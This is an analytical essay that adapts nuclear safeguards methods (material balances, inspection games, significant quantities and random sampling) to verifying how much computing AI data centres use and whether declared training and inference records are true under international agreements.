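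The inspector could detect a smaller loss if the errors for different jobs were independent. Suppose the 190 million chip-hours consisted of ten equal jobs, each with an independent error of 5 per cent. The errors would partly cancel, so σ would fall from 9.5 million to 3 million chip-hours, and the detectable loss would fall to about 10 million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10^25 operations. But jobs at one site tend to use the same chips, the same network and much of the same software. If the inspector misjudges how efficiently that software runs, the estimates for all ten jobs will probably be wrong in the same direction.

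### How large the errors really are

The 5 per cent figure is an assumption. Nobody appears to have published a measured error for a complete balance of computing at a large data centre. Baker and colleagues expect errors in estimating operations from power and in judging how efficiently a job could have run, but they do not quantify either.

Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent across all workloads, but an inspector who knows the type of job can narrow this range considerably. Suppose the inspector considers every MFU from 35 to 50 per cent equally likely for a training run. The standard deviation is then about 4.3 percentage points, or 10 per cent of the middle value. To reduce the standard deviation to 5 per cent of the middle value, the inspector would have to narrow the range to about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.1 per cent would require a range of about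 1.6 points. For comparison, Meta noticed a daily variation of 1 to 2 per cent in throughput while training Llama 3, although a regular daily cycle should largely average out over 90 days.

Estimating arithmetic from power use introduces other errors, because two chips that both draw 800 watts may do different amounts of arithmetic. A 3 per cent error in operations per joule would make the smallest detectable loss at the example site about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, even with perfect power meters.

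Metering the whole building instead of the chips alone would increase the error. The chips at the example site draw about 80 megawatts when they are all working. Suppose cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment use another 40, and the only meter, at the building's power supply, shows 120. If the inspector can estimate the 40 megawatts to within 5 per cent, the error is 2 megawatts, or 2.5 per cent of the chips' power.

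Over decades of inspections, the IAEA has compared operators' measurements with its own and used the differences to estimate the random and systematic errors for each plant, material and method. Inspectors of AI computing have no such record. They could start one by asking operators to run test jobs whose size the inspectors already know, then comparing the estimated sizes with the actual ones.

Experience with nuclear measurements also suggests some caution about errors calculated from an instrument's design. Burr and colleagues discuss a common method of measuring enrichment from gamma rays. Calculations predicted random errors of about 0.5 to 1 per cent, but comparisons of real measurements of uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide showed 2 to 4 per cent. The drums' walls vary in thickness, for example, and conditions at a plant are less controlled than in a laboratory.

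An underestimate of this kind raises the false alarm rate. If the true σ is twice the assumed one, a threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms will give about 21 per cent. The inspector may then raise the threshold until the alarms stop, which doubles the smallest loss the test can detect.

### When the operator can choose the error

The 3.3-sigma rule also assumes that the total measurement error is normally distributed. Burr and colleagues justify this assumption for nuclear balances on the grounds that each one combines many measurements. When many separate errors add up and none dominates, their total tends towards a normal distribution, whatever the distributions of the individual errors.

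Perhaps only one error matters in a balance of computing, however many chips it covers. If each of 100,000 chips had its own random error of 5 per cent, the errors would almost entirely cancel, leaving an error of about 30,000 chip-hours in a total of 190 million. If the inspector instead assumed an MFU that was wrong by 5 per cent for every chip, the error would be 9.5 million chip-hours. Adding more chips doesn't bring that shared error any closer to a normal distribution.

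The curve should also be centred above zero, because even an honest data centre will usually have some chip-hours that nobody can verify. If an honest site normally has 6 million of these, the threshold has to rise from 15.6 million to 21.6 million chip-hours. A dishonest operator who kept better records than usual could then use this allowance for secret work.

A more serious objection is that the operator can influence the error. The 3.3-sigma calculation assumes that σ and the average error are the same whether or not somebody is cheating. Stealing plutonium doesn't change the calibration of the inspector's instruments, but an operator who wants to do secret computing has a reason to find faster software for the declared work and hide it.

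In the earlier example, an operator who secretly reached an MFU of 50 per cent when the inspector assumed 40 could hide 38 million chip-hours. The 3.3-sigma rule is supposed to give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of detecting any loss above 31 million. But the gain in speed would cancel the loss almost exactly, so the balance would show only the original 6 million, well below the threshold, and the inspector would raise no alarm. The operator can deliberately choose how much to hide so that it matches the gain in speed.

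The inspector can respond by replacing the best estimate of MFU with the highest value that anybody could plausibly achieve, as Baker and colleagues recommend. The calculation then gives an upper limit without any assumption about a bell curve:

Most operations that could be undeclared = active chip-hours × peak operations per chip-hour × highest plausible MFU − verified operations

As before, assuming too high a figure counts against an honest operator. If the inspector assumes 45 per cent and the operator really achieved 40, the declared work accounts for 169 million chip-hours instead of 190 million, and the shortfall rises from 6 million to about 27 million. The inspector then can't rule out that the chips carried out up to 4.4 × 10^25 undeclared operations.

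That limit would fall below 10^25 only if the highest plausible MFU were no more than about 40.2 per cent, so this operator would have to run within 0.2 percentage points of the best achievable. Even if the inspector verified every active hour, the margin would be only about 1.4 points. Real training runs probably differ by more than that for innocent reasons.

The conflict remains if the inspector assumes an MFU between the two extremes. Suppose honest operators achieve anything from 38 to 42 per cent, and a cheat could reach 42. The same declared work takes 200 million chip-hours at 38 per cent and 181 million at 42. To avoid accusing the slowest honest operator, the inspector has to tolerate that difference of 19 million chip-hours, which a cheat running at 42 per cent can use for undeclared work. Assuming a higher MFU gives the cheat less room, but increases the shortfall the inspector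 has to allow honest operators by the same amount.

Random errors come on top. If they amount to 1 per cent of the verified work, or 1.9 million chip-hours, the rule becomes:

Smallest detectable loss = range of honest and dishonest efficiency, in chip-hours + 3.29σ

In the example, this is 19 million + 6.3 million, or about 25 million chip-hours. Better meters can reduce only the 6.3 million. To reduce the 19 million, the inspector needs evidence of how the declared job ran, such as the physical signatures discussed earlier or a trustworthy counter on the chips.

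### Inspection as a game

Statisticians working on nuclear safeguards recognised long ago that they had to account for a deliberate opponent as well as measurement error. Hartmann (1977) modelled a reprocessing plant whose operator could take material within the measurement uncertainty of the material balance, falsify data, or do both, and calculated the best strategies for the operator and the inspector. In *Material Accountancy*, a chapter of *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) call nuclear safeguards the verification regime with the most experience and the most intensive research behind it.

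Avenhaus and Zamir model the problem as a game between an operator and an inspector. The operator decides whether to divert material and, if so, how much to take in each period. The inspector sees the balances and decides whether to raise an alarm. Both lose something from a false alarm, but the inspector loses most from an undetected diversion and the operator from a detected one.

If timing doesn't matter, the game splits into two parts. First, the inspector finds the test most likely to detect the operator's most evasive plan at any given false-alarm rate. The two sides' gains and losses then determine which false-alarm rate the inspector should use. This means the rate, which the 3.3-sigma rule sets at 5 per cent by convention, can be calculated.

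Avenhaus and Zamir show that this version of the game has no stable outcome in which the operator is always honest. An inspector who was certain of the operator's honesty would expect every alarm to be false and so would never raise one, which would let the operator cheat safely.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, finds a way out of this. The inspector announces the false-alarm rate in advance, in a way that the operator believes, and always carries out the test. The operator now does better by staying honest if:

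Detection probability > (d + f × α) ÷ (b + d)

Here d is what the operator gains from an undetected violation, b is what it loses from a detected one, and f is what it loses from a false alarm. If d equals b, f is a tenth of b, and the false alarm probability is 5 per cent, the detection probability needs to be only slightly above 50 per cent.

With a σ of 9.5 million chip-hours, a loss of about 16 million would meet that condition, about half the 31 million given by the 3.3-sigma rule. If the harm to the operator from being caught were nine times its gain from the violation, a 10 per cent chance of detection would be enough, and the inspector could deter a loss of about 3.5 million. If the gain were nine times the harm, the inspector would need a 90 per cent chance of detection and could deter only losses of about 28 million or more. Heavier penalties can therefore partly compensate for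 poor measurements, if the operator believes they will be imposed.

The inspector can also adjust the false-alarm rate to the size of the loss to be deterred. When gain and penalty are equal, a rate of 2.3 per cent is enough to deter a loss of 19 million chip-hours. To deter a loss of 9.5 million, the inspector would have to announce a rate of about 16 per cent, so roughly one in six balances with nothing missing would lead to an investigation. An AI company might accept that if investigations were quick and private, but not if each one stopped its chips.

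These calculations need a figure for what a government would gain from a secret model, which nobody can measure. They also still assume a bell curve, so an operator with secretly faster software would defeat this test too. Avenhaus and Zamir's general model could accommodate a better version, because it lets the operator's actions affect what the inspector observes. In that version, the operator would choose a utilisation as well as an amount of secret work, and the inspector would choose an assumed MFU as well as a false-alarm rate.

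Nobody appears to have solved that game for computing. A cheat would presumably run the declared work as fast as possible, so the inspector would again need a ceiling on MFU, with a margin for random error and an alarm rate that makes cheating unattractive. Announcing the ceiling in advance would give honest operators time to improve their software, but a cheat would also know exactly what speed it had to exceed.

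## How much unaccounted computing would matter

At the example data centre, the inspector could not account for 6 million chip-hours. Better measurements would make that figure more reliable, but somebody would still have to decide whether that much computing could do serious harm. Nuclear safeguards use the significant quantity to make this judgement about missing material.

### Where the 8 kilograms came from

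The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The 25 kg could be in 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent or in 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent. For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing before anyone can use it in a bomb, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

The agency uses these amounts to set a goal for its inspections. At the end of a balance period, it wants to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity or more from the plant. Smaller diversions are still unacceptable, since safeguards apply to all the material in a state's peaceful activities.

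INFCIRC/153 referred to "significant quantities" in 1972 without giving a number. The IAEA left that to a group of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which proposed figures in 1977. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) says that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them as such. The agency has since added the figures to its glossary.

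Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, consider the values too high. They want the agency to cut them by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. They base this on estimates of how much material a bomb needs, which depends on its power and its designers' skill. They estimate that a 20-kiloton explosion takes 6 kg of plutonium with low technical capability and 3 kg with high capability. A 1-kiloton explosion takes 3 kg and 1 kg, respectively.

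The IAEA's significant quantity includes the material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacturing, which could explain part of the gap between its 8 kg figure and NRDC's lower estimates. The agency warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A low-skilled state that lost a quarter of its 8 kg would have 6 kg left, the amount NRDC estimates it would need for a 20-kiloton bomb. But processing losses can't plausibly explain the gap between 8 kg and the 1 kg that a skilled designer might need for a small bomb. The IAEA's figure is therefore easier to defend for a state's first, fairly simple weapon than for a more advanced one.

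Lower values would also be much harder to meet. At the reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, reliably detecting an 8 kg loss already requires measurements accurate to 0.03 per cent, and detecting a 1 kg loss would require about 0.004 per cent. This is a practical reason to keep the 8 kg figure, but it doesn't change how much plutonium a bomb needs.

Cochran also points out that significant quantities are defined inconsistently. A stock of 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent contains one significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is roughly three significant quantities.

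### Thresholds in AI laws

No agreement sets a significant quantity for computing. The nearest equivalents are thresholds in AI laws, which all apply to the computing used to train a single model.

| Law | Threshold | Position in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | The model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
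| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10^26 operations | In force | Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the European rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

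MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators changed their definition of a frontier model to match California's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York will fine developers at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

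Legislators used size to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and none of these thresholds was calculated from the amount of computing a particular harm requires. The IAEA's advisers could work out how much plutonium a bomb needs, but legislators had no equivalent device to base a calculation on. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, although it is equally dangerous in both places. The revenue test has no nuclear counterpart, because 8 kg of plutonium is equally dangerous whether the state holding it is rich or poor.

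The European figure is also only a presumption. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

A legal threshold determines which declared models attract extra duties, while a detection goal would determine how much undeclared computing an inspector must be able to find. If an agreement nevertheless used one of the legal thresholds as its detection goal, the choice of threshold would greatly affect the chance of detection. At the example data centre, a run of 10^25 operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours and a run of 10^26 takes 69 million. With a 5 per cent error in the verified work, the balance would have an 18 per cent chance of revealing the smaller run and would almost certainly reveal the larger one, provided the operator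 is not secretly using faster software.

For verification purposes, Baker and colleagues define computing as large-scale if it would keep thousands of high-end AI chips busy for several months. They chose this limit to follow the size of projects near the leading edge, and suggest that a practical scheme might start at hundreds of thousands of chips. A much lower limit would intrude on smaller computers, and sampling could not easily distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Their limit therefore depends partly on what inspectors can manage, much as the IAEA's old verification goal depended on its instruments.

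### Better algorithms, faster chips and lower prices

Plutonium's physical properties do not change, but the amount a bomb needs also depends on the bomb's design. By NRDC's estimates, better design halves the plutonium needed for a 20-kiloton bomb, after which physics limits further savings. Better algorithms similarly reduce the computing needed for a model of a given ability, but nobody knows how far those savings can go.

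Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing needed for some dangerous ability falls threefold each year. A run that takes 10^25 operations today would take 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. On the example site's chips, the run would shrink from 6.9 million chip-hours to about 257,000. To keep the same chance of detecting the run, the inspector would have to make the balance 27 times as accurate.

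Training can also become cheaper because chip prices fall, even if it takes as many operations as before, so a run could drop below a threshold set in money while staying above one set in operations. New York's law originally applied only if training took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations at the example site would cost about $139 million. At $1, the same run would cost $69 million and fall outside the law. Faster chips would reduce the number of chip-hours. Neither change would affect the number of operations, but better algorithms can reduce the number needed to train an equally capable model.

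Whether a computing threshold should go up or down over time depends on the concern. The threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but it has to rise as models grow if the concern is the most advanced models of the day.

France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's computing threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although the figure dated from 2023 and tens of models were expected to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The IAEA's provisional figures have lasted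 for decades, and a computing threshold could be just as hard to change but go out of date much sooner.

Baker and colleagues recommend reviewing technical limits periodically. They suggest that if the world needed more time to prepare defences, states could slow the growth in available computing by restricting the manufacture and purchase of AI chips, and perhaps large experiments on new algorithms. They describe this option as costly.

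### The same chip-hours can do very different harm

The IAEA sets a separate significant quantity for each kind of nuclear material. An agreement on computing could try the same approach, such as one limit for training and another for inference. But when material is missing from a plutonium account, the inspector knows it is plutonium, whereas chip-hours are unaccounted for because the inspector couldn't establish what the chips did. The inspector would therefore have to apply the limit for the most dangerous use those chip-hours could have had.

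The 6 million missing chip-hours at the example site could have been used to train a model, using 8.6 × 10^24 operations, or to run an existing one. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. Even at a quarter of the site's usual efficiency, the missing hours would be enough for about 15 trillion tokens. These could be harmless customer conversations or part of a huge fraud campaign.

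At the other extreme, a single answer of 1,000 tokens takes one of the site's chips about a third of a second at its usual efficiency. If that answer contained a crucial step in making a weapon, it might matter more than the other 15 trillion tokens, and no balance could detect it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a leading model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous, and that a small model may be enough for some narrow military uses.

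The IAEA needs only one exception of this sort for plutonium. Its 8 kg figure applies only to plutonium with less than 80 per cent plutonium-238. A laboratory can check that threshold, but there is no comparable test for chip-hours.

### Starting from an existing model

A developer who wants a model with a forbidden ability can adapt an existing model instead of training one from the beginning. Suppose the existing model took 10^25 operations to train, and adapting it takes another 1 per cent. The adaptation needs about 69,000 chip-hours, which 32 of the example site's 100,000 chips could supply in 90 days. That is 0.03 per cent of the site's available chip-hours in that period.

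The laws can deal with this when developers declare their models honestly. The EU counts the cumulative computing used for training. New York's total includes the original training run, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. On a cumulative count, the adapted model would total 1.01 × 10^25 operations and fall under the European rules. But an inspector looking for secret work in the data centre would still have to find the 69,000 chip-hours, because the first 10^25 operations may have taken place years earlier in another country.

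Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The National Law Review reported that an earlier version of New York's law explicitly covered models made this way.

Starting with enriched uranium is a similar shortcut. Making the 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium in the earlier example took about 5,800 units of separative work from natural uranium. It would take about 1,900 from reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, and only about 530 from uranium enriched to 20 per cent. So a state with a stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent may already have done more than nine-tenths of the work.

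The earlier enrichment work is stored in uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. They keep the partly enriched uranium in the accounts, and it has its own significant quantity. The earlier computing, by contrast, is stored in a file of weights. If the developer has published that file, anyone can have a copy, and inspectors can't seal every copy.

The detection goal would therefore have to specify the starting point as well as the number of operations. For example, it might be the amount of computing needed to turn the best publicly available model into a forbidden one. The goal might have to fall whenever somebody published a better model. It could quickly become too small an amount for any balance to detect, and then the agreement would have to rely on other evidence.

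Cankaya leaves other researchers to work out how much evasion would be dangerous. He asks whether a cheater would need several secret training runs to defeat a treaty meant to slow AI development, how large those runs would have to be, and what the answer would be for inference.

### Whether totals are worth checking

The same paper doubts that totals are much use in the first place. Cankaya imagines an agreement between the United States, China and others with rules such as these:

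- Advanced models must reason in text that people can follow.
- Developers must report models during and after training.
- Nobody may use a model, even internally, until it is on an approved list.
- Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

He argues that the total operations used to train a model, or the split of computing between training and inference, would provide little information about compliance with these rules. He wants evidence that can identify every forward pass (one passage of data through a model). He thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A system that could detect this should also detect unapproved models and secret training. He asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

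Baker and colleagues also want to check the content of declared work, but their total is all the computing a data centre could have done, whereas the total in Cankaya's first example is the computing that went into one model. They need the data centre's total because examining the declared jobs, however thoroughly, cannot reveal an undeclared one.

How much the total helps depends on the rule.

| Rule | What a total can show | What else the inspector needs |
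|---|---|---|
| A state may own only a certain amount of computing power | Whether the declared chips exceed the limit | A search for hidden data centres |
| No training run may exceed a certain size | Whether enough computing is missing for such a run | Proof that the declared jobs were genuine, and the same search |
| Developers must report all large models | Whether an unreported one could have been trained there | The same |
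| Only approved models may run | The most that an unapproved model could have done in the missing hours | Evidence of which model ran each declared job |
| Nobody may use AI for fraud | Almost nothing | Evidence of what users asked and what the model answered |
| Models must reason in readable text | Nothing about the declared models | Inspection of their design and output |

Some rules need less checking than the table might suggest. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement restricts only training, the inspector need not examine every inference job. The inspector only has to establish how much of the computing went into training and then inspect that part. If a rule merely requires a company to run a certain model, the inspector doesn't need to know the total amount of computing, because the work can be checked directly.

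Cankaya's criticism is strongest for the rules on fraud and readable reasoning, because a company could break both while accounting for every chip-hour. It is weaker for the rules on reporting and approval, because secretly training a large model from scratch takes a lot of computing, which a sufficiently accurate balance could reveal. For small models, or small changes to existing ones, he is right about those rules as well.

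Baker and colleagues accept this limit when they define the scope of their work. They would expect to verify a rule that applied to 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one that applied to all of it, because breaking the stricter rule might take very little computing. Verifying a ban on even a small amount of dangerous biological data would therefore require evidence about the data itself, even if all the chip-hours were accounted for.

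## Testing whether the declared records are true

The balance for the example data centre credits the operator with 190 million chip-hours of verified work. Rerunning all of it would be impractical, so the inspector would have to check a small random sample and accept the rest based on the results. The amount of false work the operator could hide depends on the size of the sample and the quality of each check. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with stores full of cans and drums, and their sampling statistics suit computing better than most other parts of nuclear accounting.

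### Two places to hide a loss

Suppose a plant keeps 800 kg of plutonium in 400 cans of 2 kg each, and its operator secretly takes 8 kg. The IAEA distinguishes two ways the operator could conceal the removal.

In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the operator adjusts the records to show the 792 kg that remain. Nothing in the records is false, but the missing 8 kg becomes part of MUF, and the operator hopes that measurement error is large enough to explain it. In "diversion into D" (the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's), the operator leaves the records at 800 kg. MUF stays at zero, but some cans now hold less than their labels state, and the only way to find out is to measure those cans.

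A data-centre operator has the same choice in principle. Leaving secret work out of the records would add to the 6 million unaccounted chip-hours at the example site, but recording it under a false description would put it among the 190 million that the inspector has accepted, and the balance would look normal.

Only some auditors have to worry about false records. Burr and colleagues note that international inspectors consider whether a nuclear plant might alter its own accounts, whereas domestic safeguards guard only against loss or theft. Similarly, a cloud company can trust its own billing system to measure customers' use, but an inspector from a rival state can't rely on that system.

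The IAEA calls items such as discarded waste and corrections to the accounts "MUF tuners". If nobody verified them, an operator could adjust them to give MUF any desired value. A data centre operator could misuse records of crashed jobs and maintenance in the same way, so the inspector should sample those as well as records of finished work.

### How inspectors test a store

Inspectors first sort the items into strata, groups of similar items that they can measure in the same way. They then choose items from each stratum at random. The IAEA's basic formula for the sample size is:

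n = N × (1 − β^(1/F))

N is the number of items in the stratum, and the inspector accepts a chance β of missing the diversion. F is the smallest number of items someone would have to falsify to get the amount in question. Someone who wants 8 kg from the store has to empty at least four cans, so F is 4.

The agency commonly uses three verification levels, which give a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one false item. For the 400 cans, the formula gives samples of 22, 64 and 176.

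An operator could also take some of the plutonium from each of many cans. If half were missing from eight cans, a sample of 101 cans would be enough for the 90 per cent level. If 20 grams were missing from every can, any sample would include a false item, but a shortfall of 1 per cent is much harder to recognise than an empty can. The IAEA therefore distinguishes the selection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes a false item, from the identification probability, which is the chance that the measurement shows it to be false. The verification level covers only selection, so the chance of detection can be lower.

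Some tests have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a seal is intact or whether a can emits the expected radiation. They are quick and will catch an empty can. Others measure a quantity, which the inspector compares with the declared one:

Relative difference = (operator's value − inspector's value) ÷ operator's value

If a can is labelled 2.00 kg and the inspector measures 1.94 kg, the difference is 3 per cent. That would be suspicious if the random error were 1 per cent per can, but a 1 per cent difference would not. Most of the error usually comes from the inspector's measurement, because inspectors often have to use portable instruments. Burr and colleagues put the operators' errors at 2 per cent or less.

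Averaging over many cans helps inspectors detect small shortfalls, but it doesn't reduce calibration error. Suppose inspectors measure 36 cans and find an average of 20 grams missing. Scaling that up to all 400 cans gives a D of 8 kg. Averaging reduces the random errors to about 3 grams per can, but a calibration error of 0.5 per cent would still be 10 grams per can. D would then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 kg, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have only a 60 per cent chance of detecting the loss. Inspectors often combine quick tests on many items with precise measurements on a few.

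The IAEA also recalculates material unaccounted for (MUF) using its own measurements wherever it has them. Plutonium missing from falsely labelled cans then counts towards MUF, so the recalculated figure is useful against both kinds of diversion. The balance of chip-hours is similar because it treats chip-hours as accounted for only if the inspector has verified the work.

### Sampling the records of computing

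Suppose the operator of the example site divides the 190 million declared chip-hours into 190,000 segments of 1,000 chip-hours each. Equal segments are important because an inspector who instead drew whole jobs from a list of thousands of small experiments and one enormous training run would probably miss the training run.

Now suppose the operator has falsely described a run of 10^25 operations. It took 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.65 per cent of the declared work. The inspector's chance of detecting it is approximately:

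Detection probability = 1 − (1 − f × r)^n

Here f is the share of segments that are false, r is the identification probability and n is the number of segments in the sample. If the inspector recognises every false segment, 62 random segments give a 90 per cent chance of finding one. If the inspector recognises only half of them, 62 segments give a 68 per cent chance, and a 90 per cent chance requires 125.

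| Chance of detection | Example site, every false segment recognised | Example site, half recognised | Site ten times as large, every false segment recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 segments | 13 | 61 |
| 50% | 19 | 38 | 190 |
| 90% | 62 | 125 | 629 |

Rerunning 62 segments takes 62,000 chip-hours, which 29 similar chips could provide over the 90 days. The site ten times as large needs 629 segments and 291 chips, because the same run is a tenth as large a share of its work. At both sites, the reruns take about 0.03 per cent as much computing as the work they check, and an operator can buy the extra chips. The balance scales far worse, because its percentage error would have to be ten times smaller at the larger site, and nobody can buy a tenfold better estimate of how efficiently a job could have run.

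Sampling takes little effort partly because, as Cankaya points out, inspectors need to catch only one instance to expose a violation that a government wants to keep secret.

Sorting the segments into strata would let the inspector use a different test for each kind of work, but it would not reduce the total much. If the site had 60 million chip-hours of training and 130 million of inference, the inspector would need 19 training segments and 42 inference segments to have a 90 per cent chance of selecting part of the false run, whichever group it was in.

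The figure of 125 segments is optimistic because it assumes that the test recognises each false segment independently. Segments of the same false job will probably all pass or all fail together. If the test can't recognise some kind of falsehood, r is zero for that kind and more samples don't help. The badly calibrated instrument in the plutonium store poses the same problem, except that here an operator can deliberately look for falsehoods the test misses.

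Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If one truthfully declared segment in a thousand fails to match, a sample of 62 has a 6 per cent chance of at least one mismatch, and a sample of 629 has a 47 per cent chance. Cankaya warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, a fault in the checking software or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and that a cheat could falsely blame one of the innocent causes. He wants both sides to test the system in advance to learn its usual errors, and to agree on a procedure for deciding whether each mismatch came from error or malice.

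When IAEA inspectors find a defect, they can draw a follow-up sample. An auditor of AI computing could start the same way, by checking other segments of the same job. An error caused by a stray bit flip should not recur in those segments, but one caused by a false description of the job should.

### What a rerun confirms

The usual way to check training records uses snapshots. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the scheme and credits it to Jia and colleagues. The developer periodically saves the model's weights and a list of the data used. An inspector can later load one snapshot, run the declared code on the listed data and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. The inspector can repeat this on random segments to test the chain of snapshots from the untrained model to the finished one.

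Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added two safeguards in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, which leaves less freedom to choose them afterwards. A model also temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it, so the inspector can use its snapshots as some evidence of whether a particular item was used. In their experiments, these checks caught all the attacks then known from research on the snapshot method.

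A run of 6.9 million chip-hours has about 6,900 segments. For a model with 70 billion weights, saving a snapshot at each segment boundary would take nearly a petabyte of storage for the weights alone. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed for each rerun without increasing the number of samples, but the developer would have to store more snapshots.

A successful rerun confirms that the declared code and data produce the recorded result. It does not establish whether the work was permitted or how many chip-hours it originally took. An operator could declare the right code, data and result but overstate the chip-hours, then use the excess for undeclared work.

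The inspector can check the claimed chip-hours in the same way as the weight on a can's label. If reruns on identical chips took on average 5 per cent fewer chip-hours than declared, the projected difference for the whole site would be 9.5 million chip-hours. That would be the computing equivalent of D, and it would be larger than the forbidden run. However, the rerun uses the declared software, so it can't show whether the operator had a faster version. Baker and colleagues also say that more research is needed on how to detect code and data designed to mislead an inspector who reruns only part of a job.

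### Arithmetic that does not repeat

Two runs of the same job can give slightly different results even if nobody has tampered with them, because chips round their sums and the rounding depends on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip, the software and the other work in progress. During training, each step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow.

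One response is to tolerate a small mismatch. For inference, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has a trusted copy of the model predict each token from the same random seed, then compares its predictions with the tokens the operator's system produced. Rounding should cause few mismatches, and a different model should cause more. For training, *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients (the adjustments calculated for the weights) and bases the permitted difference on the variation seen in experiments.

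This makes the rerun a measurement with an error, like weighing a can, and an operator might exploit any variation the inspector tolerates. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that statistical checks can limit such misuse but not eliminate it. It proposes reproducing the rounding exactly instead. The researchers simulated in software the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip from different generations, and predicted the exact outputs of language models running on them. The inspector would need to know certain settings of the original system but would not need the same chips.

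If exact reproduction works, the rerun becomes a yes-or-no test. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and a slightly false segment fails as clearly as a completely false one. A nuclear inspector weighing a can does have to make that decision, because even the best scale has some error.

Exact reproduction of training has also advanced during 2026. In June, *OVIG* called it difficult to deploy in optimised training systems. In November, *ReplayAudit* (2026) reported replaying 2,100 steps of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and reproducing every step to the last bit. The experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The special arithmetic changed the models' accuracy by no more than 0.011 percentage points, and the largest model needed about 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single high-end chip. A leading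 training run uses many thousands of chips and also has to fix the order in which they combine their results, so the experiments do not show whether exact reproduction works at that scale. But the technical report for V4, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes software libraries for repeatable arithmetic, which suggests that large developers have their own reasons to want it.

There is much less evidence about how often a rerun would detect a false record. *ReplayAudit* tested two kinds of forged evidence twice each, and the system rejected all four forgeries and accepted five honest records. The experiment was designed to check that the rules were enforced, not to estimate a detection rate. If the four attempts had been independent random trials, a test that detects only half of all forgeries would still have detected all four about 6 per cent of the time. The 50 per cent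 in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

Trials against determined opponents could supply a better one. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the company is building, which uses network taps and DiFR to rerun work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a testbed on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes negative findings too.

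### Rerunning work without seeing it

A nuclear inspector can take a few grams of plutonium oxide to a laboratory without learning much about the rest of the plant. An AI inspector's computers need the whole model, the code and some of the data to rerun even one segment of training, and they may need customers' conversations to rerun inference. A sample of 62 segments is a small share of the work, but any one of them could contain the company's most valuable secret.

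The reruns could take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya's sealed facility at the operator's site would give the inspector only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. Several computers from different suppliers would repeat the calculation, so that neither side had to rely on the other's chips.

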